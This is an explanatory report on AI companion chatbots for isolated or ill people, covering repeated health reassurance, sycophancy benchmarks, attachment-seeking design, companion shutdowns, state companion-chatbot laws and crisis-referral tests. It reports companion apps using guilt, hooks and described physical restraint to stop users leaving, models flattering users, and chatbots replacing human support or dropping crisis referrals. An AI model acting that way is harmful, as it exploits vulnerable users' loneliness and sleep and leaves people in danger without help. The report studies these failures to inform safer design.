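A chatbot could make it easy to go over the same problem repeatedly, since it never changes the subject or brings up problems of its own. Even good listening could contribute. Asking "What did she say?" is helpful the first time a woman describes a painful call with her sister, but on the twentieth night it invites her to relive the call.

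This is also mostly extrapolation. One of the researchers on the French trial suggested brooding as a reason for the harm, but that was a guess made after the result. *Rumination as a Mediator* is about people who brood alone. To test the idea, researchers could compare a chatbot that keeps exploring the same upset with one that, after a few evenings, asks whether anything has changed and what the user would like to do about it.

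### The eighth question about a lump

Suppose a woman who lives alone finds a small lump in her neck on Sunday evening. By one in the morning, before any doctor has seen the lump, she has asked a chatbot eight times whether it is cancer.

The first time a user asks about a lump in her neck, the chatbot should tell her that many neck lumps are swollen glands that go down by themselves, that some are serious, and that she should arrange for a doctor to examine this one. By the eighth time, she has heard all that. Another answer might calm her for ten minutes, but language models can answer the same question differently each time, and if the chatbot mentions lymphoma for the first time, she has something new to fear. The chatbot might also give in and say it is sure the lump is nothing, which it can't know, and she might then not see a doctor.

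Refusing to answer would break the cycle of repeated reassurance, at least within one app. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline questions a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have gone on for hours. But a user who is alone in the middle of the night can open another chatbot in seconds. If their next message would have been that they are having trouble breathing, a paused chatbot would not receive it. Zaboski and colleagues also say that never answering is not ideal.

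A third option is for the chatbot to point out the repeated questions and check whether its medical advice needs to change: "You've asked me this eight times tonight, and the answers don't seem to help for long. I can't tell from here what the lump is, and a ninth answer wouldn't change that. Has anything about it changed since this evening?" If nothing has, the plan is still to ring the surgery when it opens, and the chatbot can help her write down what to say. Then it can offer to talk about something else until she feels sleepy. If she asks again, it can repeat the plan in one sentence and return to the other subject.

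The reply should not blame her. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) found that feelings of guilt increased with the intensity of reassurance-seeking, so scolding her could easily add to her distress. This reply borrows from exposure therapy, and its effect in a chatbot is untested.

### When the worry is right

Doctors and relatives sometimes dismiss real symptoms as anxiety, as people with invisible pain know well. A chatbot that learned to treat repeated questions as a sign of anxiety could do the same to far more people. If a woman asks about a lump eight times, that is evidence that she is frightened, but it doesn't help determine whether the lump is cancer, because people with cancer are frightened too.

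The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in cost. One more unnecessary answer might prolong a bad night, whereas talking her out of an appointment could delay treatment for cancer. A safe rule for repeated questions therefore needs at least these parts:

- The chatbot answers the medical question fully the first time, including how soon to see someone and which changes would make it urgent.
- It never treats repetition as a sign that the symptom is harmless.
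- It treats any new or changed symptom as a new question. It can ask about changes once, but asking every time would send her back to prod the lump.
- The advice to see a doctor stands until one has examined the lump, however often she asks. After that, the chatbot can remind her what the doctor said to watch for.
- It doesn't diagnose her with health anxiety, or store "worries about her health" in memory as a ready explanation for the next symptom.

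The limit applies only to repeating an unchanged answer. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* argues that overcautious answers can feed health anxiety too, so adding a new warning to every reply would not be a safe alternative.

### Measuring and reducing sycophancy

The simplest tests check whether a model agrees with a stated opinion. Shi and colleagues used 900 such questions, each with one answer that suited the user and one that didn't. Llama chose the agreeable answer 96% of the time. Training with a varied tone reduced that only to 90%, while a well-chosen set of instructions reduced it to 77%. Even with the best instructions for GPT-4o-mini, that model chose the agreeable answer 89% of the time.

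Other tests have a simulated user push back. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes one by Kim and colleagues, in which ten models faced growing pressure to change their answers in medical conversations. The test ranked the models differently than an earlier sycophancy test did, so a model that does well on one test may not do well on another.

Scoring whole conversations better reflects how people use companions. On Weilnhammer and colleagues' scale, where 1 means no concern and 10 means clearly harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 and the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.0. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Individual clinicians' scores correlated only moderately with the automated scores (0.49), but slightly less with one another's (0.41).

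In the same study, the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less worrying for at least the next five exchanges. A company could use this by having a safety checker like Solace's judge the whole conversation as well as the latest reply.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the chatbots people were using at the end of 2026. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested them without the memory and hidden instructions that a companion app adds. A test for companions would keep memory on and have the simulated user ask about the same lump on several evenings, mentioning on one of them that it has grown. A good companion would stop repeating itself but still notice that the lump had grown.

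## Affection, neediness and the loss of a companion

Attachment-seeking behaviour is anything a chatbot does that invites or deepens a bond with the user. It ranges from remembering the name of a user's sister to begging the user not to log off. A chatbot that gives a woman accurate advice about the lump in her neck can also tell her that it missed her. Some of this behaviour is valuable to a person who spends most days alone, but it can also increase usage, and with it the company's advertising and subscription income.

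### Six ways to deepen a bond

The table lists the main forms, roughly in order of how much pressure they put on the user.

| Behaviour | Example | How it can serve the user | How it can serve usage figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | "How was Monday's scan?" | Saves repeating a long medical history | Makes it costly to switch to another app |
| Expressing care | "That sounds like a rotten night." | Helps the person feel heard | Makes chats pleasant enough to prolong |
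| Claiming feelings | "I missed you." | Can comfort or amuse someone who wants it | Gives a reason to come back |
| Claiming needs | "I get lonely without you." | Seldom, though some people enjoy looking after a virtual pet | Makes staying away feel like neglect |
| Sending unprompted messages | "You wanted to ring your sister today." | Supports a plan the person made | Reopens the app |
| Resisting goodbye | "You're leaving already?" | Only if something urgent remains unsaid | Lengthens the session |

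One way to judge a companion's behaviour is to ask whether the company would keep it if its income didn't depend on how long people chatted. Remembering a user's medical scan easily passes this test. A reminder to ring a sister passes if the user asked for one, but an afternoon message saying "I've been thinking about you" probably doesn't. Claims by the companion to have feelings are the hardest to judge, because some users want them and the company also profits from them.

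### What companion apps do when people leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot when they could just close the app, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there. They found such pressure in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness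 companion.

The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others were claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer, hinting that there was more to say, and describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

The audit shows how the apps behaved, but not why. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may have been popular because they were clingy. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that Character.ai offers a character called "possessive boyfriend". Some clinginess could also come from romantic fiction in the training data. Whatever the cause, Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave.

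De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. An asterisk marks a rating that did not differ reliably from the one for a neutral goodbye.

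| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something still to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43* |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48* |
| Claimed need for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

In the paper's main result, these replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large because most people who got a neutral goodbye sent nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds. That is a small loss on one evening, but a companion could repeat the tactic every night with someone who badly needs sleep.

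Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint of something still to tell made them more curious but didn't make them expect more enjoyment than a neutral goodbye did. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one tried to comfort Jessie.

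De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure trust directly. The nearest substitute is the intention to quit, which suggests that open neediness and coercion would drive users away. But the hint kept people longest without increasing their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies therefore can't rely on complaints or cancellations to detect this tactic and will have to check their chatbots' replies for it.

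### When a chatbot seems to need care

Guilt had no measurable effect on how long people stayed with Jessie, but they had known her for only 15 minutes. De Freitas argues that a companion's claims to have needs could influence people more in a longer relationship. People have separate motives for seeking comfort when they are distressed and for giving it to someone who seems distressed. A companion that says it will be lonely appeals to both, so a user who logs off gives up a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning someone.

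De Freitas suggests that feeling responsible for a chatbot could draw people away from friends and family, because they would be directing their care to the chatbot. Older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible, since they have fewer others to look after. Nobody has yet tested whether this sense of responsibility leads people to see less of others.

There is better evidence that people respond to a machine's apparent distress. In an experiment described by Knox and colleagues, people left a small robot on more often when it fearfully objected to being switched off than when it made no objection, and many gave compassion as their reason. Knox and colleagues also quote a Replika user who wondered how his companion would go on if he could no longer talk to her. Although he knew she was a program, the thought put him off talking to her for a day. Someone with a life-limiting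 illness would have more reason to worry about leaving a companion behind.

Looking after something can also be a pleasure. Knox and colleagues allow an exception for an AI pet designed to be cared for, if the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. It is reasonable to also require that the user can neglect the pet without penalty. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, died if children ignored them, and the children were upset. A patient who comes home after two weeks in hospital shouldn't find a companion that appears to have suffered.

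### Turning affection up and down

The best evidence on how affectionate a chatbot should be comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted very keen on a relationship. The keener versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed more interest in the user.

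The researchers could have written five sets of instructions, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions, for example by asking it to act more like a tool. They changed the model's internal calculations instead:

1. AI models wrote thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages, one reply seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one.
2. The researchers used these pairs to train a steering vector, *v*, which is a list of numbers that can be added to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Adding *v* made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.
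3. They multiplied the vector by a strength, λ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

The model behaved normally at λ = 0. In a separate test, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

The appeal of affection faded with use. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions a little less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. They found the two equally helpful throughout. A company that chooses a personality from ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

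Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder (out of 100) when the week's conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects peaked at λ = 0.5, because the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, much closer to that peak than to the cold end of the scale.

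None of this changed people's well-being. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make even a modest average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely. The friendly versions did lift people's mood slightly more during conversations, but this advantage shrank over the month.

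The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations may have failed to help people rather than harmed them. That comparison is less secure, though, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

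Some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. As noted earlier, the overall share of people who did so is weak evidence of dependency, but comparing the randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed this pattern for every 11 who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than political ones with a relationship-avoiding chatbot. "Wanting" was measured by whether people agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, and this sadness rose mainly in the last week, when the study was about to end. People might feel the same at the end of an evening class they enjoyed. The finding is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that people had lost control of their use or that using the AI harmed them.

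Half the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed this, but it made no difference to their well-being or to how much they liked the chatbot. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool. A designer can probably let a companion remember a user's diagnosis without making the user much more attached to the companion.

Affection also made the model more sycophantic, which matters more to patients. On a standard test, it gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at λ = −1.5 and 89% of the time at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ.

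The trial didn't select people for illness or isolation, and participants chatted for only a few minutes on weekdays, far less than some housebound people might want. Its results are a reason to doubt that a companion does more good by claiming to have feelings, but they don't prove that a lonely patient would gain nothing from such claims.

### Does simulated affection wrong the user?

Knox and colleagues count deception among the harms companions can do, and define it as being led to believe something false by another's wilful misrepresentation. An argument that simulated affection wrongs vulnerable people could go like this:

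1. The chatbot tells a user that it loves or misses them.
2. The company has no good reason to think that this is true.
3. The user comes to believe it, or acts as if it were true.
4. The user gives up something because of it, such as sleep, money or an evening with a friend.
5. It is wrong to profit from a false impression that leads a vulnerable person to do this.

The second premise doesn't require proof that AI systems feel nothing. If a company trains a chatbot to say "I missed you" because people respond well to it, the company has no evidence that the chatbot missed anyone.

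Many users would reject the third premise. Hwang and colleagues describe decades of research in which people formed bonds with on-screen characters while knowing the relationship was one-sided. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Members often reported being less lonely and having support whenever they needed it. The forum bans discussion of whether AI is conscious because its moderators think the subject distracts from what members come for. Popular posts in a supportive forum overrepresent happy users, but they show that some people benefit without believing that the chatbot feels anything, and those people haven't been deceived.

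But knowing that something is a fiction doesn't always stop people from acting on it, as the worried Replika user shows. Their beliefs can also change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month rated the likelihood that AI is conscious 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used a relationship-avoiding one, though most still thought it wasn't conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Someone who at first treats a companion's love as a story may be less sure of that after a year of talking to it.

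The fourth premise separates harmless cases from harmful ones. A man who asks for a doting companion, enjoys it and goes to bed on time has lost nothing. If the companion says it needs him when he tries to leave, it uses the fiction to change what he does. The argument is therefore strong against a companion that claims to need its user, and much weaker against affection that the user chose and can switch off.

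Vulnerability matters only if it makes one of these premises more likely to hold. A person with dementia may be unable to keep in mind that the affection is simulated. Someone with a bad back can remember this as well as anyone, and it would be patronising to forbid them make-believe because they are ill. They may still have more to lose under the fourth premise if a chatbot's demands keep them from sleeping or make them miss one of the few visits they get.

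### When a companion changes or disappears

A bond with a chatbot also depends on a company's decisions. After the Soulmate app closed in 2023, some users held digital funerals. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025 and removed GPT-4o from its main interface, some users mourned the old model. Knox and colleagues describe a similar reaction in Japan, where owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after repair services ended.

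How strongly users react to such changes seems to depend on what the companion was to them. De Freitas reports that Replika users expressed more sadness in their posts about the removal of erotic role-play than ChatGPT users did about the move to GPT-5. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines about 800 Reddit posts on losing a companion. Many users saw the companion as separate from the company's software, so after an update they thought of it as intact but trapped. They tried repeatedly to get it back by changing settings or loading old conversations into another chatbot. One user kept restoring a companion, watching it "glitch, and die again" and starting over, and described this as an addiction.

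Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easier to move on. One, who had come out as transgender with a companion's encouragement, left it to spend more time living openly offline. But people tend to leave when they are ready, so this doesn't show that giving them control over the ending reduces grief. The paper's conclusion also suggests more consistent evidence than its summary of common patterns, which lists repeated repair attempts even for users who had chosen to leave. People who weren't bothered by an update had little reason to write about it, so the accounts may underrepresent them.

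Losing a companion would probably be harder on a housebound person. Suppose a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis has talked to the same companion every evening for two years, and the company retires it. She might have nobody else to talk to, as in an outage, but this loss is permanent. If the companion also kept notes on her symptoms and helped her write to her doctor, she loses practical help too, and replacing that help means hours of typing with weak hands. Her relatives may find her grief absurd. Psychologists call grief "disenfranchised" when other people don't regard the loss as legitimate. If she stops eating properly, it may be days before anyone sees her.

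No study has followed housebound people through such a loss. The closest evidence is the nursing-home trial described earlier, in which residents' symptoms worsened after they lost a companion robot.

### What a company would owe its users

Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that no major companion platform had deliberately designed how users' relationships with their companions end. A forum summary of their proposals, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists advance notice, gradual "sunset modes" and chat records that people can read.

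The company should tell users in advance what will change, when, and whether it is permanent, because uncertainty seems to keep people trying to undo the change. Several months' notice would give someone who spends a few weeks in hospital time to see the message. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the company may have to withdraw it the same day, but it could still explain why and offer a replacement that evening.

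**Export of memory** means giving users their history in a form that they can read and another chatbot can use. For the woman with multiple sclerosis, that history includes two years of notes on her symptoms. She should be able to delete parts of it before passing it on, since it also contains things she may have told nobody else. An export could prolong the attempts at resurrection that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, but that risk is a poor reason to withhold her own medical history. The company should instead tell users plainly that another model will sound different even with the same memories.

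In **a gradual ending**, the old companion could keep running alongside its replacement for some weeks and help the user decide who or what else might fill the evenings. In one of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' mock-ups, the app suggests ending the relationship once the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety. This would be a bad rule for a housebound person, because writing to one old friend would put her only daily company at risk. Nobody has yet tested whether any of these designs reduces distress.

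The tone of the last conversation may matter too. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye. 44% did, although it took extra time and earned them nothing. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions. A final message can be warm without pretending that the chatbot is afraid of being shut down.

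A bankrupt company can't afford to keep its servers running. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to cover the server costs, or contracts that require a failing company to publish its code. Published code is little use to someone who can't run it, so insurance or a transfer to another provider would be better for most patients.

### "I should try to sleep"

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis has been talking to a companion for two hours, first about her swollen hands and then about her late husband. At half past eleven she writes, "I should try to sleep. Goodnight."

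"Already? It's so quiet here without you" would make her responsible for keeping the chatbot company. "Sleep well. Oh, but I thought of something about your husband" uses her grief to keep her in the conversation, though it might seem kinder. It also resembles the tactic that kept people longest in the experiment. Even a sincere question such as "How are you feeling about tomorrow?" gives a tired person one more thing to answer.

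A better reply is "Goodnight. I hope your hands let you sleep." It acknowledges what she said, expresses no feelings beyond ordinary courtesy and doesn't require a response.

The chatbot should delay her only if something she said earlier needs action that night. If she mentioned new chest pain and the chatbot failed to respond to it, it should tell her at once to call an ambulance. Unlike a hook, which holds something back so that she has to stay and ask, this warning gives her all the information immediately.

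She might ask the chatbot whether it will be lonely. "No, I don't sit waiting between our chats, so you needn't worry about me" is a friendly answer that lets her leave without worrying. If she comes back at three in the morning because her hands hurt, the chatbot can ask about her hands without saying it is glad she couldn't sleep. If she doesn't come back for a week, it should not message her unless she had asked it to check on her. If she apologises for being away when she returns, it can tell her she doesn't need to and ask what she has been doing.

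## Reminders, referrals and limits on use

A companion that says goodnight without trying to keep the user talking lets them decide when to stop. Lawmakers and developers often want it to do more, and most of what they ask for is one of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the chatbot does | What it is supposed to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | States that it is software | Mistaking it for a person, or becoming attached as if it were one |
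| Break prompt | Suggests stopping for a while | Long sessions that cut into sleep, exercise or other activity |
| Encouragement towards people | Suggests contact with someone, or helps to plan it | Displacement of human company |
| Referral | Directs the user to a clinician or crisis service | Illness or danger that nobody treats |

All four interrupt the conversation, which matters more to someone who has no other company.

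### What companion-chatbot laws require

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, it covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so the law, read literally, does not cover a companion that never asks about feelings unprompted. It also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, which may exempt general assistants that people confide in.

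The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice is required only once a day. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that users can't sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

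California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has a wider scope but requires less protection for adults. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

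SB 243 requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Operators must send break reminders every three hours only to users they know are minors. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have required AI reminders every three hours for all users and restricted emotionally manipulative ways of keeping them engaged.

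The crisis rules protect Californians of every age. Operators must publish and maintain a protocol for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, but not how many users followed them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

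By September 2026, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws, but only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists reminder intervals for eleven states, seven of which require reminders every three hours for adults. All the laws it covers require crisis protocols. The table adds details on Oregon and Washington from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

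| Law | In force in December 2026? | AI reminders for adults | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Yes | At the start and every three hours | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Only if the chatbot could pass for a person | Injured users |
| Washington, HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | Every three hours | Users, among others |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | From 1 January 2027 | No three-hourly reminder | Users, for $1,000 per violation |

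The newest laws focus on children. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, will replace SB 243's rules for minors, and most of its duties start in July 2027. Eichen and Leong explain that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections, which include switching off long-term memory by default. If a company chooses the second option, its chatbot could stop storing a sick adult's medical history. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a second New York law will ban a dozen companion features for under-18s from 1 January 2027.

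These laws fit isolated patients poorly. Someone who chats for twenty minutes, fifteen times a day, spends five hours with a companion but may never see a three-hour reminder. The crisis duties also depend on a user expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a person who gradually stops seeing friends and skips appointments would not trigger them.

### Could a reminder make someone lonelier?

New York legislator Alex Bores says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human. A reminder is meant to interrupt this before they become attached.

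Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, doubt that this works. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their opinion paper of February 2026, which argues roughly as follows:

1. People who are attached to chatbots already know they aren't human, and knowing this hasn't prevented the attachment.
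2. People confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them.
3. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it is supposed to weaken.
4. A reminder also tells an isolated person that their one source of support isn't a person, which could make them feel more alone. In extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The first point comes from studies of people who became attached, and these studies can't show how many others held back because they knew they were talking to software. The second has some experimental support. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things than people who believed they were talking to a person. The third is weaker,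 because someone who already knows they're talking to a chatbot learns nothing from the reminder and has no obvious reason to confide more.

The fourth point matters most for patients. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo cites research in which people who got support from a chatbot were also sad that it was artificial. This shows that knowing a chatbot is artificial can hurt, but not that a reminder every three hours makes it hurt more. Higley also writes that New York's reminder must state that the companion can't feel human emotion. The enacted text requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, which is probably less upsetting.

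There is also some reason to keep reminders. Kirk and colleagues found in a trial that a month with an affectionate chatbot can make people slightly more inclined to think AI is conscious, although nobody has shown that a reminder reverses this.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and suggest that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. A permanent label on the screen and a plain sentence at the start would inform a grieving widow without interrupting her while she talks about her husband. New York's three-hour rule applies whatever the subject of the conversation.

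### Breaks and human company

There appears to be no published trial of break prompts in companion AI, and neither New York's nor California's law includes a rationale for the three-hour interval. The way a companion normally talks may matter more than these prompts. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions ended each turn with a question, and a prompt every three hours is unlikely to counteract that. One man said that his companion's words had made him feel better, which could have been a natural place to stop, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling.

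Removing those questions could be the better way to limit use. In the farewell experiment described earlier, people who got a neutral goodbye typically left within seconds. If a chatbot does suggest a break, the break should suit what the person can do. "Get some fresh air" is useless to someone who can't leave her bed, but she may welcome a reminder of the stretches her physiotherapist set.

Many people also stop on their own. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the follow-up survey had quit after about a year. Those who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described using chatbots for companionship rose from 173 to 217. A product's original purpose is therefore a poor guide to who might need help with limits a year later.

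Encouraging users to contact other people has better indirect support, though no trial has tested a companion that regularly does this with isolated patients. Programmes that help lonely people plan contact do better than friendly calls alone, and people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Both involved a specific plan. A general suggestion, such as joining a club, is much less likely to help someone who can't manage the stairs.

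The chatbot should also find out who is safe to contact. A disabled woman whose husband controls her money and phone could be in more danger if a chatbot told her to discuss her worries with her family.

### Crisis replies over a long conversation

The best recent tests of referral used simulated users, so they show what chatbots write but not whether anyone gets help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 conversations with 17 general chatbots, run in September 2026. Each simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. One scripted refusal was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", which an isolated person might well say.

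Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after the first refusal in nearly every conversation, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five product lines where the researchers compared two versions, the newer one persisted less.

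More persistence isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about the user's safety after the subject changed, while the Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply to a refusal. The more telling failure is that only 2% of the replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. The person might hate phone calls or have had a bad experience with a crisis line, and repeating the number would solve neither problem.

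Companion apps did much worse than general assistants at referring users to crisis support in a test by Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play six people in crisis through 960 conversations of 20 turns each. When the simulated users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for Replika and three Character.AI characters, and 82.9% for four general assistants.

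Companion apps averaged 29.2 harmful behaviours per conversation with a simulated elderly widow who was planning suicide, compared with 7.7 for general assistants. Bereaved older users also received more replies that put the chatbot in place of human company. Some of this reflects the choice of chatbot characters, since one was a deliberately hostile "Bully Cheerleader", but Replika and a Character.AI "Therapist" also did badly. An OpenAI model scored the conversations, which may have favoured OpenAI's own chatbot, though probably not enough to explain such a large difference. The simulated users were set in Singapore, so the results don't show whether the apps complied with American laws.

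People in distress often don't say so. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London to test whether chatbots detect signs that come one at a time. In nine scripted scenarios, a user asked for help with everyday tasks and mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the twenty-first message or spread over the conversation. Two of the support workers decided how strong a response each scenario needed, from gently suggesting support to putting safety before the task.

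| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 suggested support or went further in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, so the lowest figures don't mean that the models ignored nearly everyone. But the support workers wanted something firmer than a suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. The researchers tested the models without the hidden instructions, memory and extra safety filters that a finished product may have.

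The same standard could produce many false alarms among people who are ill. The signs of depression were poor sleep, poor appetite, low motivation, difficulty concentrating and withdrawal from others, and chronic pain or its treatment can cause all five. A chatbot that firmly told every person with these signs to seek mental health care would often be wrong, and some people would hear the advice as another suggestion that their pain is in their heads. But pain doesn't rule out depression, so the chatbot has to ask about the signs.

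### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they train for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their models respond to distress, which Peart and colleagues summarise. OpenAI worked with 170 mental health experts to help its models recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. It reported that GPT-5's compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Peart and colleagues' results suggest that such scores may not hold for distress that emerges gradually.

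The companies have mostly published aims for handling emotional reliance. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, particularly attachment to a model at the expense of relationships and obligations. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, allows Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. This aim is sensible for an isolated patient because it doesn't require the chatbot to withdraw before the patient has other support, but it doesn't show whether users end up with more support.

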